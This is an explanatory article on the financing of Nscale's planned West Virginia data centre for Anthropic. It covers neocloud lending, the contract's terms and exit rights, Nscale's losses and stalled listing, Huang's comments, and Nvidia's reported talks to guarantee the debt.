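# Nvidia's talks to guarantee Nscale's debt for an Anthropic data centre

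## Who is Nscale, and how does a company like it pay for a data centre?

In late October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale would spend the money on a 460-megawatt data centre in West Virginia that the AI developer Anthropic plans to use. The Information first reported the talks on 29 October, in *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. According to *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026), two days later the parties had signed nothing and could still change the terms.

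Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI developers use to train and run their models, and it already owns shares in Nscale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in August 2026 to rent computing power at the West Virginia site for six years for about $45bn (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Nscale would buy Nvidia's chips, house them and rent them to Anthropic, but it did not yet have the money to do so.

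### What a neocloud sells

Nscale is a neocloud, meaning a young company that builds data centres, fills them mostly with Nvidia chips and rents out the computing power. Older cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also sell storage, databases and office software. A neocloud sells little besides computing power, often in very large blocks to a handful of customers, which in Nscale's case include Microsoft.

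The difficulty for a neocloud is that it has to find a site with enough electricity, put up a building, buy the chips and get them running before the customer owes it anything for the service. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs running in September 2026, and about 461,000 when counting those under contract but not yet running. So roughly 95% of the chips Nscale had promised to customers were not yet running.

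Nscale's accounts show the same gap. By mid-November it had active and signed contracts worth $105.8bn over their full terms, of which only about $6.4bn were active, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. Most of the total depends on data centres that Nscale has still to finance and build. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reported from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that its revenue was $33.0m in 2025 and $140.6m in the first half of 2026, when it lost $1.02bn.

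### From bitcoin to AI

Nscale was spun out in 2024 from Arkon Energy, a bitcoin-mining company that began in 2021 with a 5-megawatt facility in Brisbane. Arkon later bought a hydroelectric-powered data centre at Glomfjord in northern Norway and expanded it from 30 to 60 megawatts. In December 2023 Arkon's chief executive, Josh Payne, announced $110m of new funding, some of it to prepare an AI cloud service, according to Computer Weekly. Payne ran the new company, and Glomfjord was its first site. Data Center Dynamics reported at the launch that Nscale was building its service around chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival, but also offered some older Nvidia models.

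Bitcoin mining and AI computing both involve running many chips on cheap electricity, and a miner moving into AI already has sites and power connections. A reorganisation in May 2026 placed Arkon under a new parent company, Nscale Limited, so the mining business that the group grew out of is now one of its subsidiaries.

Payne funded Nscale's early growth by selling shares in the company. Nscale raised $155m in December 2024 and $1.1bn in September 2025, in a round led by the Norwegian industrial group Aker that included Nvidia, Dell and Nokia (Nscale, 2025). It then raised $433m from investors in exchange for a right to shares later. In March 2026 it raised a $2bn round at a valuation of $14.6bn. That total included the earlier $433m (Nscale, 2026), so the new money was about $1.6bn.

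Nscale's valuation had risen very fast. Aker invested $285m in cash and land in September 2025 for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). If the whole stake came from that investment, the deal valued Nscale at about $3bn, a fifth of the valuation investors accepted less than six months later.

These rounds total about $3.3bn, which is a lot for a company founded in 2024 but far less than it needs to fulfil $105.8bn of contracts. Most of the rest has to come from lenders.

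### Land, building and chips

A data centre needs money for three things, and they appeal to different lenders because they hold their value differently.

**Land and power** come first and are the hardest to borrow against, since undeveloped land earns nothing, even with a permit. Shareholders tend to fund this part. In 2025, for example, Aker received Nscale shares partly in exchange for the Norwegian land on which the data centre would stand. In March 2026, Nscale announced that it had agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, and with it the Monarch campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, West Virginia. Monarch will generate all its own electricity, which spares Nscale a wait for a grid connection but adds the cost of a power station.

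**The building**, with its cooling and electrical equipment, can last for decades and pass from one tenant to another. Banks and bond investors are used to lending on such property. In May 2026, Nscale borrowed $790m for its 108-megawatt data centre at Narvik in Norway from Nordic and Dutch banks and Norway's state export credit agency, according to The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026). Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale, described the loan as senior secured project financing in *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). "Secured" means that the lenders can seize the project's assets if the borrower stops paying, and "senior" means that they are repaid before other creditors.

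**The chips** lose value quickly as Nvidia brings out better ones, so lenders want their money back within a few years and want to know who will rent the chips in the meantime. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, were early to lend against chips. Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the $1.4bn chip-backed loan that Nscale signed in February 2026 for sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. The loan was mainly for chips that customers had already contracted to use, and it covered only part of the purchase price. Nscale had to find the rest itself, which is one reason a neocloud that borrows heavily also keeps selling shares.

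In July 2026 Nscale arranged a loan that fits none of these categories, a $900m revolving facility with twelve banks, among them J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*, compared it to an overdraft, because Nscale can draw the money, repay it and draw it again for any project that needs it. Stanciuc seems a little generous in also treating the list of banks as a sign of confidence in such a young company. At least half of the twelve were also working on Nscale's stock market listing, and banks often provide credit lines to companies whose share sales they want to run.

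### How a delayed-draw loan pays out

The February loan was a delayed-draw term loan, the usual way to finance chips. According to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*, the lenders commit the full sum at the start, but the borrower draws it in stages as the hardware is installed.

Suppose a neocloud has a $1bn loan of this kind for a cluster that it will install in ten equal batches. When the first batch is in place, the company draws $100m and pays interest only on that amount, usually plus a small fee on the undrawn $900m. The customer starts paying for the first batch while engineers are installing the second. If the project stalls after three batches, the lenders have $300m at stake, backed by three batches of working chips. The borrower avoids paying interest on money that would otherwise sit in a bank account for a year.

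A company can therefore owe much less than it has arranged to borrow. At the end of June 2026, Nscale had signed the $1.4bn chip loan and the $790m Narvik loan, but its total debt was only $137.4m.

On 31 August Nscale announced two more delayed-draw loans, together worth about $3bn. Up to $1.85bn would buy two generations of Nvidia systems for a campus in Ward County, Texas, including Vera Rubin, the generation planned for the Anthropic building. Up to $1.2bn would pay for chips and refitting at a smaller site in Madison, North Carolina. Both loans received investment-grade ratings, which are high enough for cautious lenders such as insurers and pension funds. Nscale did not disclose the interest rates or the exact ratings, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*.

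The borrower in Texas is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC, a separate company from Nscale itself. This is normal in project debt. The project company owns the assets, receives the customer's payments and owes the loan. Usually, the lenders have first claim on everything it owns and are protected from financial problems elsewhere in the group.

### Why the customer matters more than the borrower

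A company losing a billion dollars in six months can still obtain an investment-grade loan, because lenders to a project company care mostly about where the repayments will come from. If a rich and reliable customer has signed a contract to pay for the chips for years, and those payments go to the lenders first, the finances of the company between them matter much less.

The clearest evidence comes from CoreWeave, an American neocloud that took out three large chip loans on very different terms within six months in 2026. Lenders set the interest rate on each loan as a margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for dollar loans.

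| CoreWeave loan | Size | Margin over SOFR | What stood behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | $8.5bn | 2.25 points | Chips and a customer contract, reportedly with Meta |
| May 2026 | $3.1bn | 4.50 points | Chips for two large customers without investment-grade ratings |
| August 2026 | $2.6bn | 5.50 points | Chips on shorter customer contracts |

Moody's rated the March loan A3, well within investment grade, and Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) called it the first investment-grade financing of its type. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) put the Meta contracts behind it at $19bn or more. The May loan paid for equipment for two weaker customers, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*, and its margin was twice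 the March loan's, which adds $22.5m a year for every $1bn borrowed. The August loan was more expensive still, and CoreWeave said Moody's rated it Ba2, two steps below investment grade.

In April a Morningstar analyst, Luke Yang, told Fortune (2026) that CoreWeave's improving rates and ratings showed creditors growing more comfortable with neoclouds. The two later loans cast doubt on that as a general rule. Much of the improvement seems to have been due to Meta's contract rather than to CoreWeave itself. Lenders also became more cautious over the summer. CoreWeave's bankers first offered the August loan at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points and had to raise it to find buyers (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026).

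CoreWeave's fixed-rate debt shows the same pattern. The company said part of the March loan carried a fixed rate of about 5.9%. In June it sold ordinary dollar bonds at 9.625%, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes* (2026). Both debts have their final repayment in 2032, but the bonds' rate is about 3.7 percentage points higher.

Even with a strong customer, lenders face one large risk: the data centre may open late or never. In July 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave an A+ to loans on twelve finished data centres whose investment-grade tenants had leases of 15 to 20 years. In May it had given a BBB, four steps lower, to $14bn of notes for an unbuilt campus in Michigan that also had a tenant for every building. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the tenants, but lenders to an unfinished project also depend on the builder to finish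 it.

### What a guarantee adds

A guarantee, or backstop, is a promise to cover some or all of another company's obligation if that company fails to meet it. The guarantor normally pays nothing upfront, and it never has to pay if the company meets its obligation.

Some invented numbers show why lenders value it. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 5% chance in any year that a borrower will default, and expects to recover $60 of every $100 by selling the assets. Its expected loss is 5% of $40, or $2 a year, and it will want at least two extra percentage points of interest to make up for that. Now a guarantor with a 0.1% chance of failing promises to cover the whole shortfall. The lender loses money only if both companies fail, and if the two failures are unrelated, the expected loss drops to a fifth of a cent. (Whether they are unrelated is a fair question when the guarantor is the borrower's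 main supplier.)

The Michigan campus has a guarantee of this sort. An Oracle subsidiary, Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, is the tenant on all four leases, and its parent, Oracle Corporation, guarantees them. The noteholders can therefore rely on the whole of Oracle for the rent, not just the subsidiary.

A guarantee's value to a lender depends on which payments it covers, up to what amount, for how long, and what has to go wrong before the guarantor must pay. A promise to cover a tenant's rent is little help if the builder runs out of money before there is anything to rent. Lenders are better protected against that risk if the guarantee covers construction. If such a guarantee also lifts the debt to investment grade, it brings in insurers and pension funds that might not have lent to the project at any interest rate.

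## What did Anthropic agree to rent, and when can it walk away?

Anthropic and Nscale signed four agreements on 25 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). The agreements give Anthropic about 460 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. Nscale would supply it from the first of three buildings at its Monarch campus in West Virginia, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in late 2027.

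Data centre companies quote capacity in megawatts because electricity, more than floor space, limits how many chips a building can run. Bloomberg estimated that 460 megawatts is roughly what 345,000 American homes draw at any one time, a figure Stanciuc repeated.

In August Aker, an Nscale shareholder, announced that Nscale had won a contract worth about $45bn, but did not name the customer. Reuters then identified it as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. When Nscale filed for its stock market listing in September, it valued the contract at up to about $44.6bn. The August figure is probably this one rounded up. The $400m gap matters less than the fact that the filing gives a maximum, so the contract could be worth less.

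### The price in smaller units

Dividing the maximum of $44.6bn by the length of the contract and the size of the building gives these figures:

| Unit | Price at the maximum |
| --- | --- |
| One year | $7.4bn |
| One month | $620m |
| One megawatt for six years | $97m |
| One megawatt for one year | $16.2m |
| One GPU for one hour | about $5.80 |

The last row is the least certain. It uses the GPU density from an earlier plan to put about 430,000 Vera Rubin GPUs into 1.35 gigawatts at the same campus. At that density, 460 megawatts would hold about 147,000 GPUs. The hourly price also assumes that every chip is available to Anthropic for every hour of the six years, though no data centre has perfect availability.

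Nscale expected revenue of $307.5m for the first nine months of 2026, according to Dina, and at full capacity Anthropic would pay it about twice that every month. The contract also let Nscale show investors a much higher contracted value before its listing. That value rose from $51bn to $103bn in about four weeks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*, and Anthropic accounts for most of the increase.

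The $44.6bn is a maximum. Nscale told investors that the amount it collects will depend on delivering the capacity and keeping it available, EconoTimes reported. Under one of the four agreements, Anthropic also owes nothing for a block of capacity until it has accepted that block, which usually means testing the new machines and confirming that they perform as promised.

So Nscale could earn less than the ceiling by delivering late, delivering less than 460 megawatts, or having machines out of service. Each month's delay to the whole building would hold back about $620m. EconoTimes does not report whether the six years run from delivery or from a fixed date, so it is unclear whether Nscale would lose that money or only receive it later. If payments fall in proportion to lost service and the building is available for 95% of a year, Nscale would collect about $370m less that year while owing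 its lenders the same interest.

### Microsoft, Google and then Anthropic

Nscale first had a customer other than Anthropic in mind. On 17 March 2026, it announced its purchase of the Monarch site's developer, which was backed by Fidelis New Energy and 8090 Industries. Nscale (2026) said it would take on the whole staff of Fidelis and the developer's own staff to form a new power division in Houston under Daniel Shapiro, an energy executive. The purchase would therefore give Nscale land for a power station and people who knew how to build one.

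The same day, Nscale announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts, all of the first phase. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree and does not normally oblige the customer to buy. Nscale (2026) described a computing service lasting several years and a long-term lease on the buildings, with the first systems arriving in late 2027.

Microsoft withdrew over the summer. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, cited a Semafor report that Microsoft did so after reviewing its data centre portfolio. Nscale had also offered the capacity to Google, which reviewed its own spending plans and declined. Anthropic then took the first building.

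The reported reasons have more to do with the two buyers' own budgets than with any fault in the site. Microsoft remains one of Nscale's two largest customers. Its other agreements with Nscale are worth about $43.8bn and run until 2033, according to *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, a September article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After OpenAI pulled out in April of plans to develop data centres with Nscale in Norway and Britain, Microsoft took over the Norwegian project and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one.

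Nscale has been good at finding replacement tenants, but it found them during a shortage of computing power and, at Monarch, before it had borrowed to construct the building. Anthropic's 460 megawatts there are also only about a third of what Microsoft had considered, leaving some 890 megawatts still to let. Nscale also lost a tenant with one of the strongest credit ratings of any company, and perhaps the chance of a cheap loan like the one CoreWeave got with Meta's contract.

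### A campus that makes its own electricity

Monarch would run on a microgrid, a local electricity network that can operate without the public one. Nscale plans to install enough Caterpillar G3500 natural gas generators to produce two gigawatts by the first half of 2028, and to expand to about eight gigawatts in 2031. It says that keeping the campus off the local grid will protect other customers from higher bills. It is looking into storing carbon dioxide underground in West Virginia to offset the generators' emissions.

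The campus's two gigawatts of generation would exceed its 1.35 gigawatts of computing by nearly half. Some of the surplus would presumably power cooling, and some would be kept in reserve for when generators break down or need servicing. A campus without a grid connection needs more reserve than most because it has no other supply. Nscale has designed the microgrid so that it could connect to the public grid later, but says this would be to export power.

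The timetable is tight. Anthropic's capacity should start to become available in late 2027, some months before the full two gigawatts of generation is due. The first building would need only about 680 megawatts at the planned ratio of generation to computing, and Nscale could install those generators first. But the generators, the building and the chips would all have to be ready by the end of 2027, about sixteen months after the signing.

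The full campus and its power plant would cost about $71bn, including $47bn for chips, according to planning documents reported by Stanciuc. If the first building's cost is proportional to its share of the campus's 1.35 gigawatts, it would be about $24bn, including $16bn for chips. That may be too low, because the first building's cost has to include roads, pipes and other works that all three buildings will use, and Nscale said in November that the Anthropic campus needed at least $30bn more.

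Is $44.6bn enough to cover that? In an illustration Nscale has shown investors, it fulfils every long-term contract it has signed and makes about $13.6bn of adjusted profit a year on about $18.1bn of revenue, TechFeed reported. That is a margin of 75%. Adjusted profit usually leaves out interest and the falling value of the chips. At the same margin, the Anthropic building would earn about $5.6bn a year before those costs, enough to pay back $24bn in a little over four years or $30bn in almost five and a half.

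The contract lasts six years. Nscale would still have the building and the generators afterwards, and could rent out the old chips at the going rate. Even so, I would treat the 75% margin with caution, since Nscale called the figures illustrative and has never run anything on this scale. If the higher cost is right, a slow start or a poor year could push the payback past the end of Anthropic's contract, even before interest.

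### The ways out

The reported exit rights all depend on Nscale failing to meet its obligations. According to 李, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting of the September filing, Nscale could lose the contract if it misses milestones set in the agreements or falls short of their strict standards for supplying computing power continuously.

The milestones protect Anthropic before the service starts. A customer that plans to train or run its models in a building from late 2027 needs to know well before then if the building will be late, so that it can rent capacity elsewhere. Contracts of this kind therefore tend to set dates for intermediate steps, such as finishing the building's shell, switching on the power or installing the first chips. 李 does not report which steps Anthropic chose, or how much time Nscale would get to catch up after missing one. That time could matter a great deal, because a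 right to leave the day after a missed date is far more dangerous to Nscale than a right to leave after six months of further delay.

Nscale had no binding commitments for the financing when it filed in September, so a deadline for raising the money would be an obvious term to include. Neither 李 nor EconoTimes reports a separate deadline of that kind. The construction milestones may have much the same effect, because Nscale cannot order some $16bn of chips without the money to pay for them. If the financing came late, the later milestones would probably slip too.

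Once the building is running, the supply standards take effect. Anthropic pays only for available capacity, so a bad month already reduces Nscale's revenue, but under the supply standards enough bad months could also let Anthropic leave. This makes the generators' reliability very important at Monarch, because a failure in the gas supply or the microgrid could stop the whole building at once.

None of these reported rights would let Anthropic leave just because it needed less computing power or found it cheaper elsewhere. This is valuable to a lender because Anthropic should stay for the full six years if the building is well run.

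Anthropic probably would not have used its rights in 2026. Demand for Claude had strained the company's systems, and earlier in the year it had tightened usage limits on some services, so it had good reason to accept capacity a few months late. A customer in that position is more likely to ask for a discount than to cancel.

The risk to Nscale is that the shortage of computing power ends by 2028. Anthropic might then welcome a missed milestone that released it from 2026 prices. Newer chips could have the same effect, by making a late delivery of Vera Rubin systems less attractive. Nscale would then have to find another tenant while rents were falling, with the debt already drawn.

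### Anthropic's side of the contract

In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale and agreements for computing power with several other large companies, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no.

In August the public knew of Anthropic's role only from unnamed sources. Two months later, both companies had confirmed it by describing the deal in filings to the American securities regulator. According to Nscale's filing, the payments depend on delivery and availability, so Anthropic would owe the full $44.6bn only if Nscale supplied everything it had promised.

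Nscale also depends on Anthropic far more than Anthropic depends on Nscale. Anthropic is Nscale's largest customer and accounted for about 43% of its contracted value at the end of August. Nscale is one of several suppliers to Anthropic. Stanciuc listed a $50bn agreement with Fluidstack, another data centre company, and a $45bn one with SpaceX, and Anthropic also has deals that involve other makers' chips. Losing the Monarch building would still be a setback for Anthropic.

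### Talks on a second building

In October, when the first building was still unfinanced, Bloomberg first reported that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing another. A source told CNBC that the proposed contract was worth about $45bn, for a 460-megawatt data centre at the same West Virginia site. It would also use Vera Rubin systems, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment to CNBC.

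Together the two contracts would total almost $90bn and use 920 of the first phase's 1,350 megawatts, about two-thirds of the capacity that Microsoft had given up. The timing would also suit Nscale, which hoped to list at a valuation of $30bn, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Eyes $45 Billion Anthropic AI Deal Ahead of $30 Billion IPO* (2026).

Nscale does not seem to have signed the second contract by mid-November. In its amended filing of 12 November, it reported contracts worth $105.8bn, only $2.4bn more than at the end of August, and still valued the Anthropic deal at up to about $44.6bn. A second contract of the reported size would raise Anthropic's share of the total from about 42% to almost 60% and give Nscale another building to pay for.

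## Why did Nscale need a guarantor, and why did Huang tell it to "try less sleep"?

When Nscale filed publicly for a stock market listing on 18 September 2026, it had contracts worth $103.4bn. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for up to $88.4bn of them, or about 85%. Rijo reported from the prospectus that Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic agreements, so more than two-fifths of the contracted value depended on a building that Nscale could not yet pay for.

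The other $15bn probably includes a contract with Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots and agreed in August to rent up to 100,000 GPUs. Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of that deal, according to Deutscher. A lender would have less confidence in a robotics start-up's promise to pay than in Microsoft's.

### Contracts, revenue and debt

Nscale gave newer figures, some of them preliminary, in an amended prospectus on 12 November. Dina reported how far they had moved since 2025:

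| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active and signed contracts | $38.0bn at year end | $105.8bn on 12 November |
| Active contracts only | $0.5bn at year end | $6.4bn on 12 November |
| Revenue | $33.0m for the year | $307.5m for nine months |
| Total debt | $78.9m at year end | $5.5bn on 30 September |

Active contracts rose from about 1% of the total to 6%, but the value of the work Nscale had yet to start also grew, from $37.5bn to $99.4bn.

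The contracts run for 5.7 years on average, which implies about $18bn of revenue a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Nscale's third-quarter revenue was about $167m, the difference between its nine-month and half-year figures. Quarterly revenue would have to grow to 27 times that size to reach $18bn a year.

The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* put Nscale's revenue at about $37m in the first quarter and more than $100m in the second, an increase of about $65m. If revenue kept rising by that amount each quarter, Nscale would need more than sixteen years to reach $18bn a year. Growth will be uneven because revenue jumps when each large building opens, but the existing sites can deliver very little of the contracted value.

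Nscale lost $1.69bn in the first nine months of 2026, up from $433.3m in the same months of 2025. About $670m of the loss fell in the third quarter. 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gave the whole $1.69bn as the third-quarter loss, about two and a half times the actual figure.

Even so, Nscale's service cost $189.6m to provide in the first half of the year, not counting the falling value of its chips, and brought in only $140.6m. That is $1.35 of cost for every dollar of revenue, up from 67 cents in 2024. Nscale probably pays for space, power and staff at new sites before customers start paying, in which case the ratio should improve as the sites fill up. It would have to improve a great deal to produce the 75% margin in the illustration Nscale showed investors.

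Nscale lost $1.02bn in the half-year, only about $100m of it from running the service and developing products. Depreciation and interest would explain some of the rest, and part may be an accounting loss that cost Nscale no cash. Companies that take investors' money and promise them shares later often have to book a loss when the shares rise in value. Nscale had taken $433m on such terms before its March funding round, which valued it at $14.6bn.

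The debt is more worrying for a new lender. It stood at $137.4m at the end of June, and EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) put it at $5.52bn three months later, forty times as much. Part of the increase may have come from the August loans for Texas and North Carolina, and part from more than $3bn of convertible financing, partly from Nvidia, that Nscale agreed in September. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on $5.52bn would be about $440m a year, or two-thirds of Nscale's annualised third-quarter revenue.

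### The missing $30bn

Nscale warned in the November filing that it would have to raise more money to run and expand its business, Dina reported. Many companies include such a warning in a prospectus, but Nscale also said that its Anthropic campus alone needs at least $30bn more. That is less than half the complete campus's planned cost, so it probably covers the first building, its chips and its share of the power station.

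Nscale had never raised anything close to that. Deutscher reported that by September 2026 Nscale had raised more than $4.6bn of debt that year. Its largest known project loan was $1.85bn for Ward County, Texas, where it plans a 200-megawatt data centre. The Anthropic campus needs sixteen times as much.

A share sale would cover only a small part of the campus's $30bn cost. In August Bloomberg's sources expected Nscale to seek up to $3bn from its listing. Lenders also rarely finance an entire project. If they lent 80% of the money, Nscale would have to find the other $6bn, about what the listing and the convertible financing would raise together. It also had eleven other data centre projects to pay for.

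Nscale could still borrow, since both August loans received investment-grade ratings. But Nscale said those loans would mainly pay for GPUs and the equipment around them. At Monarch, lenders would also have to fund a building and a gas-fired power station. If the money ran out halfway through, they might be able to seize only an unfinished site with no working chips. Anthropic was also still preparing its own stock market listing, and cautious lenders probably had less confidence in its promise to pay than they would have in Microsoft's or Meta's.

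Nscale was also short of time. Anthropic can withdraw if the financing for the first building is not in place by a deadline, according to Dina, who cited the Financial Times' reading of the filings.

Lenders want to be sure of Anthropic's payments before they commit $20bn or more, but Anthropic can leave if they miss the deadline. Investors want to know whether Nscale will keep its largest contract before they buy its shares, while the lenders would like Nscale to raise money from the share sale first. A guarantor with enough money of its own can break this deadlock, because lenders can rely on it while the contract and the share sale are still uncertain.

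### Delays, faults and a shortage of power

Nscale's building record gave lenders another reason to want a guarantee. By October some of its sites had had delays, equipment faults and limited power, according to 金融界's *新云厂商终将跨过难关”！黄仁勋谈Nscale赶工困境，强调AI算力需求依旧强劲* (2026). The article does not name the sites or give the length of the delays, so it is hard to tell how much worse these problems were than those any fast-growing builder would face.

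Microsoft also gave up a British data centre that it had planned to rent from Nscale. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, said in an October interview that the decision had to do with Nscale's difficulty in securing a reliable power supply, 金融界 reported. This is more awkward for Nscale than Microsoft's withdrawal from Monarch, which reportedly followed a review of Microsoft's own data centre plans. Nscale may not have been entirely to blame, since new data centres in Britain can wait years for a grid connection, but the result is much the same for a lender because Nscale has still lost the customer.

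Monarch would not depend on the grid, but Nscale would have to run a power station there as well as a data centre. It has little experience of running either on this scale. In September it had five working data centres, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and shared four of them with other organisations, according to Deutscher. The first Monarch building would draw nearly eight times as much power as the 60-megawatt site at Glomfjord where Nscale began.

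Lenders to Monarch would be relying for more than a year on Nscale's ability to build, while it was struggling to open smaller sites. Charging higher interest would do little to offset that risk, because a project that never opens cannot pay interest. A guarantee from a company that could afford to cover the loss would be much more useful.

### A listing without a price

Nscale might have needed less help if it could have sold its shares quickly and at a high price. It sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus in February 2026 and amended drafts in May, June and August. The public version in September left out the number of shares and the price range. American rules let a company start marketing its shares fifteen days after making its filing public, so Nscale could have started in early October. The amended filing of 12 November still left out both details.

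The likely obstacle was Nscale's valuation. Investors had valued the company at $14.6bn in March, and by September there was talk of $35bn. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) reports that FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, thought that figure looked heroic and pointed out Nscale's limited track record. In October the reported target was $30bn, still about twice the March figure, and investors doubted that too. The Anthropic campus alone needed about as much money as the valuation Nscale hoped for.

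Some of Nscale's disclosures may not have helped. Payne's total pay for 2025 was £17.2m, The Week reported, around two-thirds of the company's revenue that year. In March, Nscale had appointed Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, and Sheryl Sandberg, the former Meta executive, as directors. They may reassure some investors, but neither is known for having experience in building power stations.

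Nscale might still have been able to list at a lower valuation. To raise $3bn, it would have had to sell a tenth of the company at a $30bn valuation, or about a fifth at the March valuation. Existing shareholders would have disliked selling more, but the campus would have received the same money. The greater danger was that too few investors would buy at any price Nscale would accept, as had just happened to a very similar company.

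In October, Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company in which Nvidia also owns shares, dropped its plan to list in Australia after struggling to win over global investors. It had hoped to raise as much as $5.5bn at a valuation of about $30bn, the same as Nscale's target. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of one of Australia's largest pension funds, said Firmus's story was compelling but its valuation was not, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*. Elice, a South Korean neocloud, did go public, but its shares performed badly.

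Nscale needed both lenders and shareholders for its largest project just as both were becoming harder to persuade. The whole sector was falling, borrowing costs were rising, and investors were asking whether the money going into AI data centres would ever earn a return. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies' shares, had its longest losing run since 2008.

### What Huang said in Berlin

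Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was in Europe that month, signing deals with companies and trying to persuade politicians and business leaders that AI was safe and sustainable. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) reported that, at Nvidia's conference in Berlin, he urged Europe's AI industry to get going and promoted a modular system for building data centres quickly.

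The new products included the DSX Pod, a small data centre in a shipping container. Nvidia installs and tests the servers, wiring and plumbing beforehand, so the customer only has to connect the pod to power and other pods. It would help a neocloud whose buildings are late and whose equipment is faulty, but not one without electricity.

Huang discussed Nscale's troubles at a press conference at the event on Thursday 22 October. A Dina headline gave his advice to the company, in English, as "try less sleep". The fullest account, from 金融界, is in Chinese and omits the reporter's question. In it, Huang recalled telling Nscale's people to come on, do a good job and work day and night, and added that this was all there was to it. Nscale did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

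Huang followed the remark, which on its own sounds like a joke at the expense of a late supplier, by defending the neoclouds, and was very confident that they would find a solution. He argued that they had excellent customers and very strong demand, and lacked only working capital. On the same day he told the American broadcaster CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts".

Huang also thought people were judging the neoclouds too harshly. These companies were building some of the largest and most complex computing systems in the world while managing construction, supply chains and delivery at the same time. Huang said an infrastructure company might once have taken three years to build a data centre, but now everyone criticised a builder that could not get one running in six months. Nvidia's own product cycle is part of the reason for the hurry, because a chip that sits in a warehouse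 for a year may enter service alongside a better one.

Much of this fits Nscale, which has large contracts with two important customers but has to spend most of the money before they pay. Companies normally use working capital to cover that kind of timing gap.

But calling Nscale's problem a shortage of working capital makes it sound much smaller and safer than it is. Working capital usually means money to cover the weeks or months between paying suppliers and being paid by customers, and Nscale already had a $900m credit facility that could do that. The Anthropic building needs at least $30bn for years, from people willing to bear the risk that Nscale never finishes it.

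Money can buy spare equipment and more engineers, but it cannot quickly produce a grid connection, which Nscale seems to have lacked in Britain. Even excellent customers can leave, and Microsoft had by then withdrawn from both the British site and Monarch.

Huang also had good reasons to sound optimistic. Neoclouds spend most of the money they raise on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia owns shares in several of them, so a loss of confidence in neoclouds hurts Nvidia too. 金融界 took the comments as an attempt to restore the market's confidence.

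Nobody reported Huang offering Nscale any money that day, and his advice to work harder doesn't show that Nvidia planned to do anything more. The argument about working capital is better evidence of his thinking. If neoclouds lack only money, a rich supplier can rescue them without waiting for banks or shareholders to change their minds. Nvidia was already acting on that view elsewhere. By the next day, The Information had reported that Nvidia was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus.

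News that Nvidia might guarantee Nscale's debt came out a week after the press conference. Companies rarely make much progress on a guarantee worth billions of dollars in a week, so the talks had probably begun by the time Huang spoke in Berlin. He would have had good reason not to mention them, because the two sides had not settled the terms and Nscale was preparing to sell shares whose price could depend heavily on whether Nvidia guaranteed its debt.

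## What did Nvidia offer to guarantee, and what would happen if Nscale could not pay?

According to the most detailed accounts of the talks, Nvidia would guarantee the value of the Anthropic building and step in if Nscale missed its payments during construction. The sources for these terms are unnamed, and most of the terms come from a single news report.

### Two reports on the same day

Phoebe Liu of The Information first reported the talks on Thursday 29 October, citing people with knowledge of them. Bloomberg's Brody Ford confirmed the talks the same day, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Dina.

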